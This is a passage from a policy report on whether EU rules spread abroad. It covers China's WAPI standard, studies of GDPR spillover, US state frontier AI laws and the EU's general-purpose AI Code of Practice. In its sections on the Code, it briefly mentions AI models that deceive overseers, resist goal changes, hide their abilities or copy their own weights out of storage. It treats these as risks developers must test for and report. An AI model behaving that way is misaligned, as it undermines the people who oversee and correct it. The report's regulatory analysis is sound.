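Intel and other chip makers had also said publicly that they would stop selling processors in China if the rule took effect. *WAPI Standards War to Reach Washington (Again)* (2006), an article on a site about standards and law, adds that they were privately seeking help in Washington because they did not want to lose such a large market. China gave way before their threat was tested.

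China then sought international approval, submitting WAPI to ISO in October 2005. ISO put it to a vote alongside 802.11i, and members could support both. InformationWeek reported in March 2006 that 22% backed WAPI and 86% backed 802.11i. Some members objected that China had developed WAPI behind closed doors, had not disclosed parts of the technology, such as its security algorithms, and had made it incompatible with existing Wi-Fi. In January 2006 China had offered to license foreign companies and had released the cipher, but by then the ballot was more than half over.

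Chinese officials accused the IEEE of unethical behaviour, filed two appeals and walked out of a meeting in Prague that June. Both sides had lobbied hard, and several members complained about the pressure. But lobbying alone is unlikely to explain the size of the defeat, because 802.11i was already established, was open to inspection and fixed the weakness that had justified WAPI.

### The iPhone without Wi-Fi

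China still controlled which mobile phones could go on sale. Until 2009 its regulators did not approve phones with Wi-Fi, and then they approved them only if they also supported WAPI. According to Geng's *Wi-Fi-disabled iPhone awaiting MIIT approval, faces trademark dispute*, Apple prepared iPhones with and without Wi-Fi for the Chinese tests. The first iPhone it sold through China Unicom had no Wi-Fi. Apple withheld a feature rather than a whole product, as AI developers have also done in Europe.

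In April 2010 Chinese regulators approved the frequencies for a new Apple phone that supported WAPI. Dell had also added WAPI to a phone for China. CIO Australia explained that supporting WAPI need not stop a phone from using ordinary Wi-Fi, because WAPI replaces only the security part and a device can contain both.

China had asked for much less than in 2003. Apple could add WAPI to one model and keep the feature customers wanted, the cheap local compliance the cost model predicts. China had leverage over Apple but achieved little with it. Hardly anyone used WAPI, so networks were no safer, and foreign regulators had no reason to copy the requirement. In 2011 China withdrew a second attempt to make WAPI an international standard.

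### Why the results differed

| | HiperLAN | Radar rule | WAPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Published standard | Published rule, any detection method allowed | Secret algorithm until 2006 |
| Harm | None in particular | Interference that radar operators can observe | Weak Wi-Fi security, which 802.11i also fixed |
| Market access | Sole use of a new band, but rivals could sell in another | New frequencies for equipment that complied | Loss of sales for equipment that did not comply |
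| Regional version | A different product | Mostly a setting in common equipment | Costly under the 2003 plan, cheap for phones |
| Effect abroad | Some ideas passed into Wi-Fi | Changed 802.11 and helped to shape American law | None |

Openness matters more when regulators in other countries need to adopt a rule. The FCC could examine the European test and adapt it to American radar, but no foreign regulator could have done that with the WAPI algorithm, which it was not allowed to see. Openness was not enough to make HiperLAN succeed, though, and China still got Apple to make a WAPI phone years later despite having kept the algorithm secret.

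The observable harm probably mattered most for the radar rule's spread, because the American armed forces had the same problem as European ones and gave the rule powerful support in the leading country. By contrast, when the United States fought Europe's choice of 3G technology and China's WAPI mandate, it was defending American companies, and no American institution stood to gain from either rule. A European AI rule may therefore spread further if it addresses something American security agencies already fear, such as help with cyberattacks, than if it addresses a mainly European concern.

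Manufacturers also had an incentive to accept the radar rule, because it gave them 455 MHz of spectrum in Europe that they could not use before. WAPI, like the AI Act, instead put conditions on sales that foreign companies were already making.

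## Counting the spread of European rules to firms and laws elsewhere

Dated engineering documents tie the European radar rule to changes in Wi-Fi. Few rules have such clear evidence of their effects, so researchers more often count how many firms or governments elsewhere act as a rule requires. They have done this most carefully for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Since 25 May 2018, it has required companies to have a legal basis, such as the user's consent, for handling personal data. As with an AI safety rule, network effects do not help it spread.

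### Websites outside the GDPR's reach

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and counted how many other companies' servers each homepage contacted as it loaded. Websites use these companies for advertising, visitor statistics and videos, and each contact can pass on information about the visitor. Some of the companies also set a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the same device later.

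The GDPR applies if either the website or its visitor is in the EU. About 62% of the sample had an owner and an audience elsewhere, so a change at those websites could be a de facto Brussels effect. These were the changes immediately after the law took effect:

| Owner | Audience | Outside companies contacted | Outside companies setting cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Elsewhere | −4.9% | −6.5% |
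| Elsewhere | EU | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Websites with no link to the EU changed only slightly, and the change did not last. They had each contacted about 15 outside companies, so a fall of 2.2% is roughly one fewer contact for every three websites. By mid-November their contacts had risen well above the old level. Their use of cookies returned to its earlier level within about five months, whereas websites under the GDPR kept theirs down.

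Peukert and colleagues had no clean control group, because the only websites not subject to the GDPR were the ones they suspected of following it anyway. They compared each group with its own earlier trend, so another event in late May 2018 could distort the result. They checked one rival explanation, the scandal that March over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, and found that contacts with Facebook fell much more after the GDPR than after the scandal.

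Some website owners may also have cut back on cookies because they were unsure whether the law covered them, which is caution about a legal duty rather than voluntary compliance. Others may have made no decision themselves, since if an advertising company stops setting cookies worldwide, the number of cookies falls at every website that uses it. Similarly, a change by one AI model developer reaches all the products that other companies build on its model.

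Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* had a better comparison group and reached a more sceptical conclusion. The study tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 belonged to services outside the EU, mostly American, and the study used the versions shown to American visitors. The other 336 were aimed at Europeans and had to comply with the law, so they served as a benchmark for full compliance. Between April and July 2018, the European policies grew by about 60% and the American ones by about 17%.

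Longer policies do not necessarily give everyone more rights, so Frankenreiter also used a sample of policies that people had read and scored on nine GDPR requirements, such as telling users that they can have their data deleted. By October 2018, 76% of the European websites met more than half of these requirements. Of 150 American websites, 52 did so for European visitors and only 10 for American ones. Airbnb's policy of April 2018 let any user request deletion, but by January 2019 the company offered this only "in certain jurisdictions".

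Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, found that 75% of the firms they studied used the same privacy policy on their American and European websites. This and the previous finding can both be true, although they seem to conflict, because a single policy can contain a section that gives rights only to Europeans. Counting identical policies can therefore overstate how far a rule has spread.

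Frankenreiter also looked at why some firms did give everyone the new rights. Large websites were more likely to do so than small ones, though they can more easily afford to run separate systems for different customers. The share of visitors from the EU made no clear difference. Dating and adult websites also stood out, presumably because their customers care a lot about discretion. Demand and reputation fit this pattern better than cost does. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found more spillover among firms with offices in the EU, and suggest that compliance staff carry practices from one country to another.

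Companies usually differentiated between European and other users in their privacy policies. The cost model predicts this, because adding a paragraph for Europeans costs a company almost nothing. A second training run would cost far more. Frontier developers also resemble Google and Facebook more than the average website, and both companies announced their 2018 changes for users everywhere. Frankenreiter, writing in ProMarket, called those decisions "outliers, not the norm". Outliers may still be the right comparison for an industry with only a few very large firms, but two companies are weak evidence for a prediction.

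### Companies that mention the AI Act

The best-known count for the AI Act comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company. In July 2026 it published an analysis of what 2,973 companies disclose about their use of AI. Of the firms that cited the Act, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU, according to Hajdari's Euronews article *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. American companies made up 35% of those foreign firms, the largest share of any country.

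Few companies cited the Act. Only 13% had a formal policy for governing AI, and 53% of those mentioned the Act, which is about 7% of the whole sample, or some 205 companies. Fewer than 100 of them (47%) were outside the EU, and about 34 were American. These figures are uncertain because the 53% and the 47% add up to exactly 100, so Euronews may have mistaken the share of citing firms based in the EU for the share of policies that cite the Act.

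Hajdari writes that the foreign firms have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the Act applies to a Texas company that sells AI systems in France. Many of the foreign firms probably cite the Act because it binds them, and the analysis did not measure whether they treat customers outside Europe the same way.

A legal department can also cite the Act in an annual report without anyone changing how the company builds or tests its products. Only 12.4% of the companies in the foundation's own data required a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it, which suggests a gap between policy and practice. Foreign firms that cited the Act did score better than EU firms on basics such as board oversight. But companies that mention a foreign law in their disclosures are probably large and well organised already, so their scores are weak evidence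 of the Act's influence.

Even *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a sympathetic opinion article in The Brussels Times, acknowledges that mentions in company policies are not the real test. The count is also less informative about frontier safety because most of the 2,973 companies use AI rather than train it.

### Frontier laws compared

Few governments have copied the whole AI Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, names Canada and Brazil as the countries that came closest. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 when the government suspended Parliament. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024, but the lower house still had to approve it.

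Laws for the most capable models have spread further. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists developers' main duties under the law, which are to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report serious safety incidents. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which its parliament passed in December 2024, covers much more than frontier models but includes safety duties for them.

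| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | South Korea AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2026 |
| Computation used in training | 10²⁵ operations, or the Commission's decision | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office | Developer publishes it | Developer publishes it | Risk-management system, with results going to the science ministry |
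| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Monitor and respond, no fixed deadline |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from another Washington think tank, compares American state bills with the EU's Code of Practice, a proposal by Anthropic, and the voluntary commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. All of them have a similar structure, in which developers must write a safety framework, assess a model's risks, reduce those risks, and publish at least part of the framework.

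The EU, California and New York rules differ much more in what they cover. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the others', so it catches more models, and the Commission can add smaller ones. California and New York apply their strictest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California defines a catastrophic risk as, in the words of The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, "serious injury to more than 50 people" or $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental harm.

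The California and New York laws go further than the AI Act in one respect, because they cover models that a developer uses only internally. The AI Act applies to models that a company puts on the European market, so it does not clearly cover a powerful model that its developer never releases.

### Where the American laws came from

*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) found that New York's legislators took many passages of the act directly from California's SB 53, including most of the opening findings and the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". The legislature had first passed a stricter bill, which would have barred companies from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated with the bill's sponsors to bring the text closer to California's, though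 she did not publicly explain why.

California's SB 53 has a mostly American history. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, before the AI Act was final. Newsom vetoed that bill in September and commissioned a report from a group of experts. The experts published their report in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 around it the following month. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as putting parts of the report into law. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists three American advocacy groups as its sponsors. CSIS traces the law's training threshold to an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023.

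Much of the content came from developers. They had been publishing safety frameworks since 2023, and SB 53 lets each company choose its own methods and then requires it to do what it has promised. CSIS included Anthropic's proposal in its comparison because the company wrote it for legislators debating these bills. Provisions that developers disliked tended to disappear. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. SB 53 gained a requirement for outside audits in July 2025 but lost it before the final vote.

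This history doesn't rule out European influence. The EU published its final Code in the same month that Wiener rewrote SB 53, and drafts had been public since the previous November. Developers that already expected to write a framework for the EU had less reason to fight a similar duty in California. The political scientist David Vogel, who popularised the phrase "California effect", described a stronger effect. By Frankenreiter's summary, companies that must meet a strict rule in one place lobby for the same rule elsewhere so that their competitors have to meet it too.

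If that had happened here, companies would have pushed American states towards the EU's wider scope and larger fines. New York instead moved from a stricter bill to a lighter one, and Phillips-Robins and Singer report that many people saw the change as a concession to the industry. Most likely, the EU and California both drew on what developers were already doing. European rules may have made the American ones easier to pass, but nothing in the drafting history suggests that they caused them.

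The Korean case is less clear. The AI Basic Act has a category of "high-impact" AI, for uses such as health care and hiring, that resembles the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act, and Korea passed it only four months after the EU's law entered into force. This looks like a de jure Brussels effect, although Korean legislators had been debating AI bills since before the EU agreed on its own. But Korea chose the American threshold for frontier models, the fines are tiny, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. If Korea borrowed from Europe, it left out most of the provisions that would give a frontier developer a reason to change.

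### Why a law in California may matter more

Most of the leading developers are based in California. A company that dislikes a European rule can keep a model out of Europe, but it can't avoid California's rules without moving its offices and giving up its Californian customers. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Reason, a libertarian magazine generally critical of such laws, that any comprehensive AI law in California would probably become the national standard, because so many AI companies are based there and the market is so large.

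California's SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. This matters because training and internal testing are the hardest parts of a developer's work for outsiders to observe, and an official in Brussels has no access to a San Francisco laboratory comparable to an employee's. The federal government can try to override the law, but it can't treat it as a foreign attack on American companies.

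SB 53's $1 million fine is trivial to a company with billions in revenue and far below the AI Act's maximum. Phillips-Robins and Singer also question whether the states have the expertise to enforce their laws, and note that neither law specifies what officials should do with the reports they receive.

A similar law in California helps the EU but makes the EU's own influence harder to detect. Once a developer has to publish a safety framework at home, writing one for Europe takes little extra work, so companies have less reason to resist the European requirement, but the requirement also no longer changes much. The EU's remaining leverage comes from duties that California lacks, such as those for models below the American threshold and for risks like large-scale manipulation.

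Europe might gain more by making its safety reports useful to other regulators. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) imagines a developer's compliance team choosing between a safety report for Europe alone and one that other regulators can also use. If the AI Office accepts reports in any form, each government will design its own template, and the team may have to prepare five versions. Christoph wants a standard summary that lists which model the evaluators tested, how much access they had and what methods they used, so that a regulator in Japan or Australia could judge the results without repeating the tests.

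Such a format would work partly as a compatibility standard, because each regulator that accepted it would make it more useful to developers. But it would standardise only how developers report their tests, so they could keep testing as before. Christoph also expects the idea to appeal mainly to countries that import AI. Governments with their own AI industries may prefer their own systems.

### The attempts to override state laws

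By October 2026, Illinois had joined California and New York in enacting a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS notes that the Illinois law requires outside evaluation, a requirement that California and New York had both dropped. Michigan and Massachusetts were discussing similar bills.

The federal government has tried several times to stop or replace state AI laws. Congress rejected two attempts to bar them in 2025. That December, President Trump ordered a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the administration can block the RAISE Act without Congress, since the agency it asked to consider a national reporting rule probably has no power to override state law. A leaked draft of the order cited SB 53 as a burdensome law, but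 the published version did not mention it.

Later proposals would replace the state laws with federal duties. On 4 June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

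In September, Senate negotiators were working on a tougher version. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), this version would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, while still overriding state laws. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and any bill not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

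A federal law with that blocking power would constrain developers' release decisions more than SB 53 does. The AI Office can have a model withdrawn only from the European market, whereas Washington could stop a release in the developer's home country. Pressure for such a power also comes from within the United States. CSIS reports that the White House began to consider reviewing models before release after Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software vulnerabilities in April 2026.

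## What the EU asks of frontier developers, and who wrote it

The EU began drafting AI rules years before California did, but it did not design them for frontier models. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published voluntary ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI", with seven requirements that included human oversight, technical robustness, data governance and transparency. In 2021 the Commission proposed a law that would make several of these compulsory for risky uses of AI.

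The proposal classed AI systems as unacceptable, high or limited risk depending on how dangerous their use was, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A tool for ranking job applicants, for example, was high-risk. A model that can write poems, computer code and job advertisements has no single use, so it fitted badly into this scheme.

National governments began drafting provisions on general-purpose AI in late 2021, and the subject became urgent a year later, when ChatGPT appeared. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes fierce lobbying by technology companies over whether the law should cover general-purpose AI. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on the models themselves. The group's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that large technology companies had privileged access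 to senior policymakers during these final negotiations. The group campaigns against corporate influence, but it drew on internal documents for this report.

The final Act, published in July 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. It states their makers' duties briefly and leaves the detail to a code of practice, which followed a year later.

### What the early start was worth

The rewritten Act kept the early choice to treat AI as a product that somebody places on a market. This suits a medical device better than a model that might be dangerous before anyone sells it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer also places a model on the market by building it into its own product and offering that product in Europe. The exemption for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk, but the Act still leaves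 a gap for models that a developer never releases.

The EU originally chose to regulate only the uses of AI. Legislators later had to add duties on the model itself, and the 2019 guidelines and 2021 proposal gave them little to work from.

Even so, because the EU started early, its legislators already had a bill before them when ChatGPT appeared. They finished the Act less than 20 months later, more than three years after the Commission proposed it. If they had started in 2023, they would probably have finished much later, when opposition to AI regulation was stronger.

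A 2026 amending law postponed the high-risk duties, the core of the 2021 proposal, to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models, which were a late addition to the text, kept their original start date.

### The duties in order

Article 55 of the Act contains the main duties for developers of the most capable models (reproduced in Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024). They must test the models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The safety chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns these duties into ten commitments over 40 pages.

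A model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission can change this threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it is harmless, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. When the Commission adds a smaller model, it can consider the number of users, the model's autonomy or the tools the model can operate. About 33 models exceeded the threshold in July 2025, although the Code's drafters expected the rules to cover 5 to 15 companies, according to Soder and Prović's *From Code to Compliance* (2025). Soder and Prović call this a discrepancy, but it may be smaller than it looks because one company can have several such models.

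A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the AI Office can learn about a model during training. Under the Code, the developer must approve its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release.

For each major risk, a developer's safety framework must define tiers based on what a model can do. A developer might set one tier for a model that helps a biology student follow a published laboratory method and a higher one for a model that helps experts design a new pathogen. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond the current model's abilities. The developer must estimate when its models will reach the next tier and describe the safeguards they would then need. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework, and the developer reviews it at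 least once a year.

**Risk identification.** Every signatory must consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

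**Evaluation.** Developers must run "at least state-of-the-art" tests before release and lighter ones at chosen points throughout the model's life. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out a model's full abilities as the criminals or hostile groups who might misuse it. They must also guard against a model that hides what it can do. Under the Code, 20 working days counts as enough time for most evaluations.

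Independent evaluators must also test the model before release, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or the developer searches properly and finds no qualified evaluator. A model released before the Code's publication can serve as the safe comparison, unless there are other reasons to doubt its safety. The first exception is of little use to a developer whose new model is much more capable than its old ones.

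After release, the developer must give some independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not punish them for publishing what they find, and it normally may not delay publication by more than 30 working days.

A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. By the release date it must normally send the AI Office a report that justifies this judgement and includes the test results. For each relevant evaluation, the report must contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so officials can check more than the scores. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

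The developer must protect an unreleased model against insiders and against a group of roughly ten experienced hackers with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access. It must also plan for any other attackers it expects. The Code is unusually specific about security, with rules on encryption, background checks and access reviews every six months, though developers may substitute measures that achieve the same purpose.

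**Incident reporting.** Developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Breaches include a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of secure storage.

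The duties reach to different depths, and most leave the developer some important choices:

| Duty | Depth | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Documents | Whether to contest the classification |
| Safety framework | Documents | Where each risk tier begins |
| Risk identification | Documents | Which risks beyond the four are systemic |
| Evaluation | Testing | Which tests to run |
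| Outside assessment | Testing | Which qualified evaluators to use |
| Decision to proceed | Release | How much risk is acceptable |
| Safety mitigations | Release or training | Which safeguards to use |
| Security | Outside the four depths | Whether to use equivalent measures |
| Incident reporting | Documents | What corrective action to propose |

Almada and Radu's concern about abstract requirements applies most strongly to the decision to proceed with a release. The Code makes release conditional on acceptable risk, but the developer sets the criteria for what is acceptable. A regulator could challenge weak criteria, but if it doesn't, the developer is left to assess itself.

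### Training and alignment

Neither the Act nor the Code requires a particular way of training or aligning a model. The Code calls for safeguards that are "appropriate" and robust against people who try to get round them. Its examples include removing harmful material from the training data and fine-tuning the model to refuse dangerous requests, but also filtering answers and restricting access to approved customers, which leave the model unchanged. A developer can choose any safeguards, provided it can show that they make the risk acceptable.

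Of the cases in the cost model, a compulsory change to training was the most likely to make a developer leave Europe. The Code avoids that by letting developers choose a cheaper safeguard, but this also removes the most direct way of influencing how they build models.

The risk of loss of control could still force a developer to change how it trains its models. A filter can block instructions for making a weapon, but it may not contain a model that deceives its overseers or resists changes to its goals. The Code lists "misalignment with human intent" and harmful resistance to goal modification as possible sources of risk. A developer that finds such a tendency and cannot contain it may have to retrain the model or keep it off the market.

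The Code requires developers to disclose information about alignment to the AI Office: how they trained the model, which principles it should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. They should also report important changes that affect safeguards, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow. This information could help a regulator ask better questions about training, but a developer can comply without changing how it trains the model.

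### Who supplied the content

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission began drafting the Code in September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants. The chairs of the safety chapter were the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung, co-author of the 2022 forecast of a Brussels effect for AI, and Marta Ziosi, co-author of the interview study on AI standards. As vice-chairs, both have an interest in the Code's reputation, though Anderljung's forecast predates the Code by three years.

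Developers had their own workshops during the drafting. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited comments through these workshops, a survey and the working groups. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. The Commission denied that companies had more access than others.

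The lobbying is well documented. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object to the Code. These documents show what companies and governments wanted, but changes in later drafts may have had other causes.

Civil society groups also took part, but participating was harder for them. Chatham House reports that some participants praised the open process but found that its pace and the technical knowledge required were barriers. A large developer can assign specialists to read each draft, while a small rights organisation may have one person following several laws.

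Developers also shaped the Code before they were asked to comment on it, because it builds on their published safety frameworks. Soder and Prović find that the framework it requires mirrors those of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but is more specific. The Code defines "best practice" as what developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. Its definition of "state of the art" goes beyond best practice to include the forefront of research, so developers cannot lower that standard just by agreeing among themselves.

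Signatories remain involved now that the Code is finished. They have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply it consistently, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### What changed between drafts

The third draft, from March 2025, weakened the treatment of fundamental rights. The second draft had required every developer to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of risks that developers could consider. That month, members of the European Parliament protested that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

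The final Code restored part of this. Discrimination is not one of the four compulsory risks, but developers must draw on a wider list that includes it when they look for other systemic risks. They can still conclude that discrimination does not meet the definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the most advanced models.

Whistleblower protection also became weaker. Soder and Prović note that earlier drafts contained provisions on it, whereas the final text relies on the existing EU directive, which probably does not protect employees in the United States. The Code mentions not retaliating against staff who warn the authorities only as one sign of a healthy safety culture. California's SB 53 partly fills the gap.

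The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final Code, but the drafters merged several of them, so the lower count is weak evidence that the Code became less strict. The changes on rights and whistleblowers are better evidence that the text moved towards what developers wanted. However, the final version kept outside assessment, which California's legislators removed from their bill.

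### Turning voluntary practice into law

Soder and Prović see the Code more as a way to give legal force to existing norms than as an export of new European rules. The Seoul commitments, G7 principles, and British and American guidance had already called for risk management. On this view, Europe mostly wrote down what the leading developers were doing or had promised to do.

That is largely right about the content, but a binding version can still change behaviour. A company can drop a voluntary test when a rival is about to launch a better product. Under the Code, it has to keep its framework up to date, explain each revision and give the AI Office its reasons for releasing a model, which makes dropping the test harder to hide and possibly illegal.

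A binding rule can also bring slower companies up to the leaders' level. If three developers test for biological risks and a fourth does not, a duty to use the state of the art requires the fourth to test too. The leaders may welcome this because it removes a rival's cost advantage. Europe would then have leverage over the fourth company without inventing the test or changing what the other three do.

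The Code will probably have the least influence on the companies whose frameworks it copied, at least while they follow those frameworks. Its more specific additions, such as fixed deadlines for incident reports and estimates of when a model will reach the next risk tier, are more likely to have a visible effect. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with leading companies' existing practices, which gives researchers a baseline from before the duties applied.

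### Harmonised standards and their delay

Since 1985 the EU's legislators have set only essential requirements in product laws and left the technical details to harmonised standards. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law, so the authorities have to prove that it broke the law. The presumption applies only once the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

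In May 2023, before the AI Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two organisations made up of national standards bodies, to write standards for it in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then a new one in August. The standards expert Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, the need for consensus on an unusually large committee, and requirements that existing international work did not cover.

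In October 2025 the two bodies took emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and that a standard could skip the final vote if it passed a public consultation. If it skipped the vote, comments from the consultation would have to wait for the next version. By late October only one standard had appeared, on quality management.

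The European Commission can steer the work by writing the request, sending officials to meetings and refusing to approve a finished standard. It told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that seven of its representatives followed the committee as observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together.

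The Commission also decided that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, could not replace the European standard on quality management, because its purpose and concept of risk differ from the Act's. The decision protected the Act's requirements but meant more drafting, and companies that already followed the international standard could not rely on it to comply with the Act.

However, the Commission cannot dictate the technical content. It told the Ombudsman that it had no current plans to write common specifications instead, and preferred to consider guidance for companies that would have to meet the duties without standards.

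Outsiders also have trouble finding out who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that large technology companies dominated the committee. The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in a survey. But the Commission had no official statistics and could not see the experts' employers on the committee's online platform. The survey cannot settle the dispute, particularly if some "independent" experts are consultants with corporate clients. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

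These standards cover high-risk systems such as hiring tools, not the duties on general-purpose models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for those duties. Frontier developers therefore rely on the Code, which does not give them the presumption of compliance that a European standard would, and no European standard yet defines the "standardised protocols" in Article 55. The Code allows international standards to fill some of this gap, so the committees that define the protocols may not be European.

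## Whether developers changed how they test and train models

The EU based its Code of Practice on developers' own safety frameworks, so a resemblance between the Code and a company's framework can mean that the company followed the EU or that the EU followed the company. Dated versions of the documents help show which happened. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep one safety document for their own policy and another for regulators, which also helps.

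METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company tried one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By February 2025, five months before the final Code, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all had frameworks and xAI had published a draft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes these policies as a foundation for the AI Act and the laws in California and New York.

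### What changed, and when

The main changes are listed here with the legal dates that might explain them.

| Date | Who | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Drops persuasion from its main framework |
| 10 July 2025 | EU | Publishes the final Code |
| 14 July 2025 | Meta | Issues version 1.1 of its framework |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties on developers begin |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI | Issues its risk management framework |
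| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds harmful manipulation and extends safety reviews to large internal uses |
| 29 September 2025 | California | Enacts SB 53 |
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic | Publishes a separate compliance framework |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Ends its pledge to pause, and adds regular risk reports and outside review |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Adds earlier warning levels and stronger security |
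| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI | Publishes a separate compliance framework |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | AI Office gains its enforcement powers |

Two of the largest signatories were slow to update their policies. In November 2025, three months after the duties began, *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, still listed Anthropic's policy from May and OpenAI's from April as current. Most of the activity came later. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that all five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

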